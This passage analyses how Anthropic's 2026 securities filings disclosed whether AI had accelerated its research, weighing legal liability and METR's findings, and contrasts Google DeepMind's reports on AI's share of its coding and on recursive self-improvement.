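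American securities law gives a company strong reasons to be careful here. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over a registration statement that contains a materially false statement or omits something needed to keep it from being misleading, and they generally don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Courts have also accepted that describing a risk as merely possible can mislead investors if it has already happened, as a federal appeals court did in 2021 in a case about a security flaw at Google. A lawyer who knew what METR was about to publish would have wanted to change "may imminently" in the filing soon.

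Liability probably affected the timing of the disclosure more than its content. The November filings were clearer than the public August report about whether Anthropic had met its own definition. The second filing also explained that the answer was based on expectations, which the phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" leaves out. But the statements quoted from the filings contain no estimate, interval or baseline, so an investor who wanted any of these had to read METR.

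The change may have other explanations. Anthropic had newer models by November, and its expectations may really have risen. METR's conclusion that the threshold had plausibly been crossed by July could have prompted the second amendment even without the threat of lawsuits. Cotra had also said publicly that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it. All of this happened within a few days, so the sequence can't show how much liability contributed.

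The reference to expectations is also convenient for Anthropic, because it lets the company stand by its August statement about what it had observed. But it leaves open whether Anthropic already expected a doubling in August. If so, the company had met the first condition almost three months before it told investors. If not, something changed between August and November, and explaining the change would have helped readers judge both statements.

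The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) did not settle this before the sale. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, carries the standard warning that no regulator has judged whether the prospectus is accurate or adequate. The law works mainly by letting people sue afterwards. This can discourage false statements about a threshold, but it doesn't make anyone choose a good threshold or measure progress well.

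### Google DeepMind's opposite answer

In October, while METR was still at Anthropic, Google DeepMind reported that AI had not significantly accelerated its own progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and organisational investment.

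Anthropic and Google thus reported that AI wrote most of their code but drew different conclusions about acceleration. Both may be right, because writing code is only one part of research. A company can automate most of its coding while progress still depends on computing power or good ideas. The share of code that AI writes is therefore a poor measure of progress, although it is easy to count and publicize.

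The 88% figure is not strong evidence against acceleration, because research can speed up while people still steer it, as when one researcher steers ten AI agents. METR found that at Anthropic, too, AI was mainly helping people do research rather than working alone. Google's steady index is more relevant because it measures roughly what METR measured. But Google also had to explain why one model was above the trend, and it attributed this to computing power and investment rather than AI assistance. METR had considered similar explanations at Anthropic and ruled out computing power only after seeing internal data.

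Google's account soon became harder to interpret. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The pace of progress may have changed within weeks, or Kavukcuoglu may have been using a broader definition than the October report. AI may also be contributing a lot to new models without making them arrive faster than the old trend, if each improvement is getting harder to find. To tell these explanations apart, outsiders would need the index scores of Google's internal models and the dates its staff began using them.
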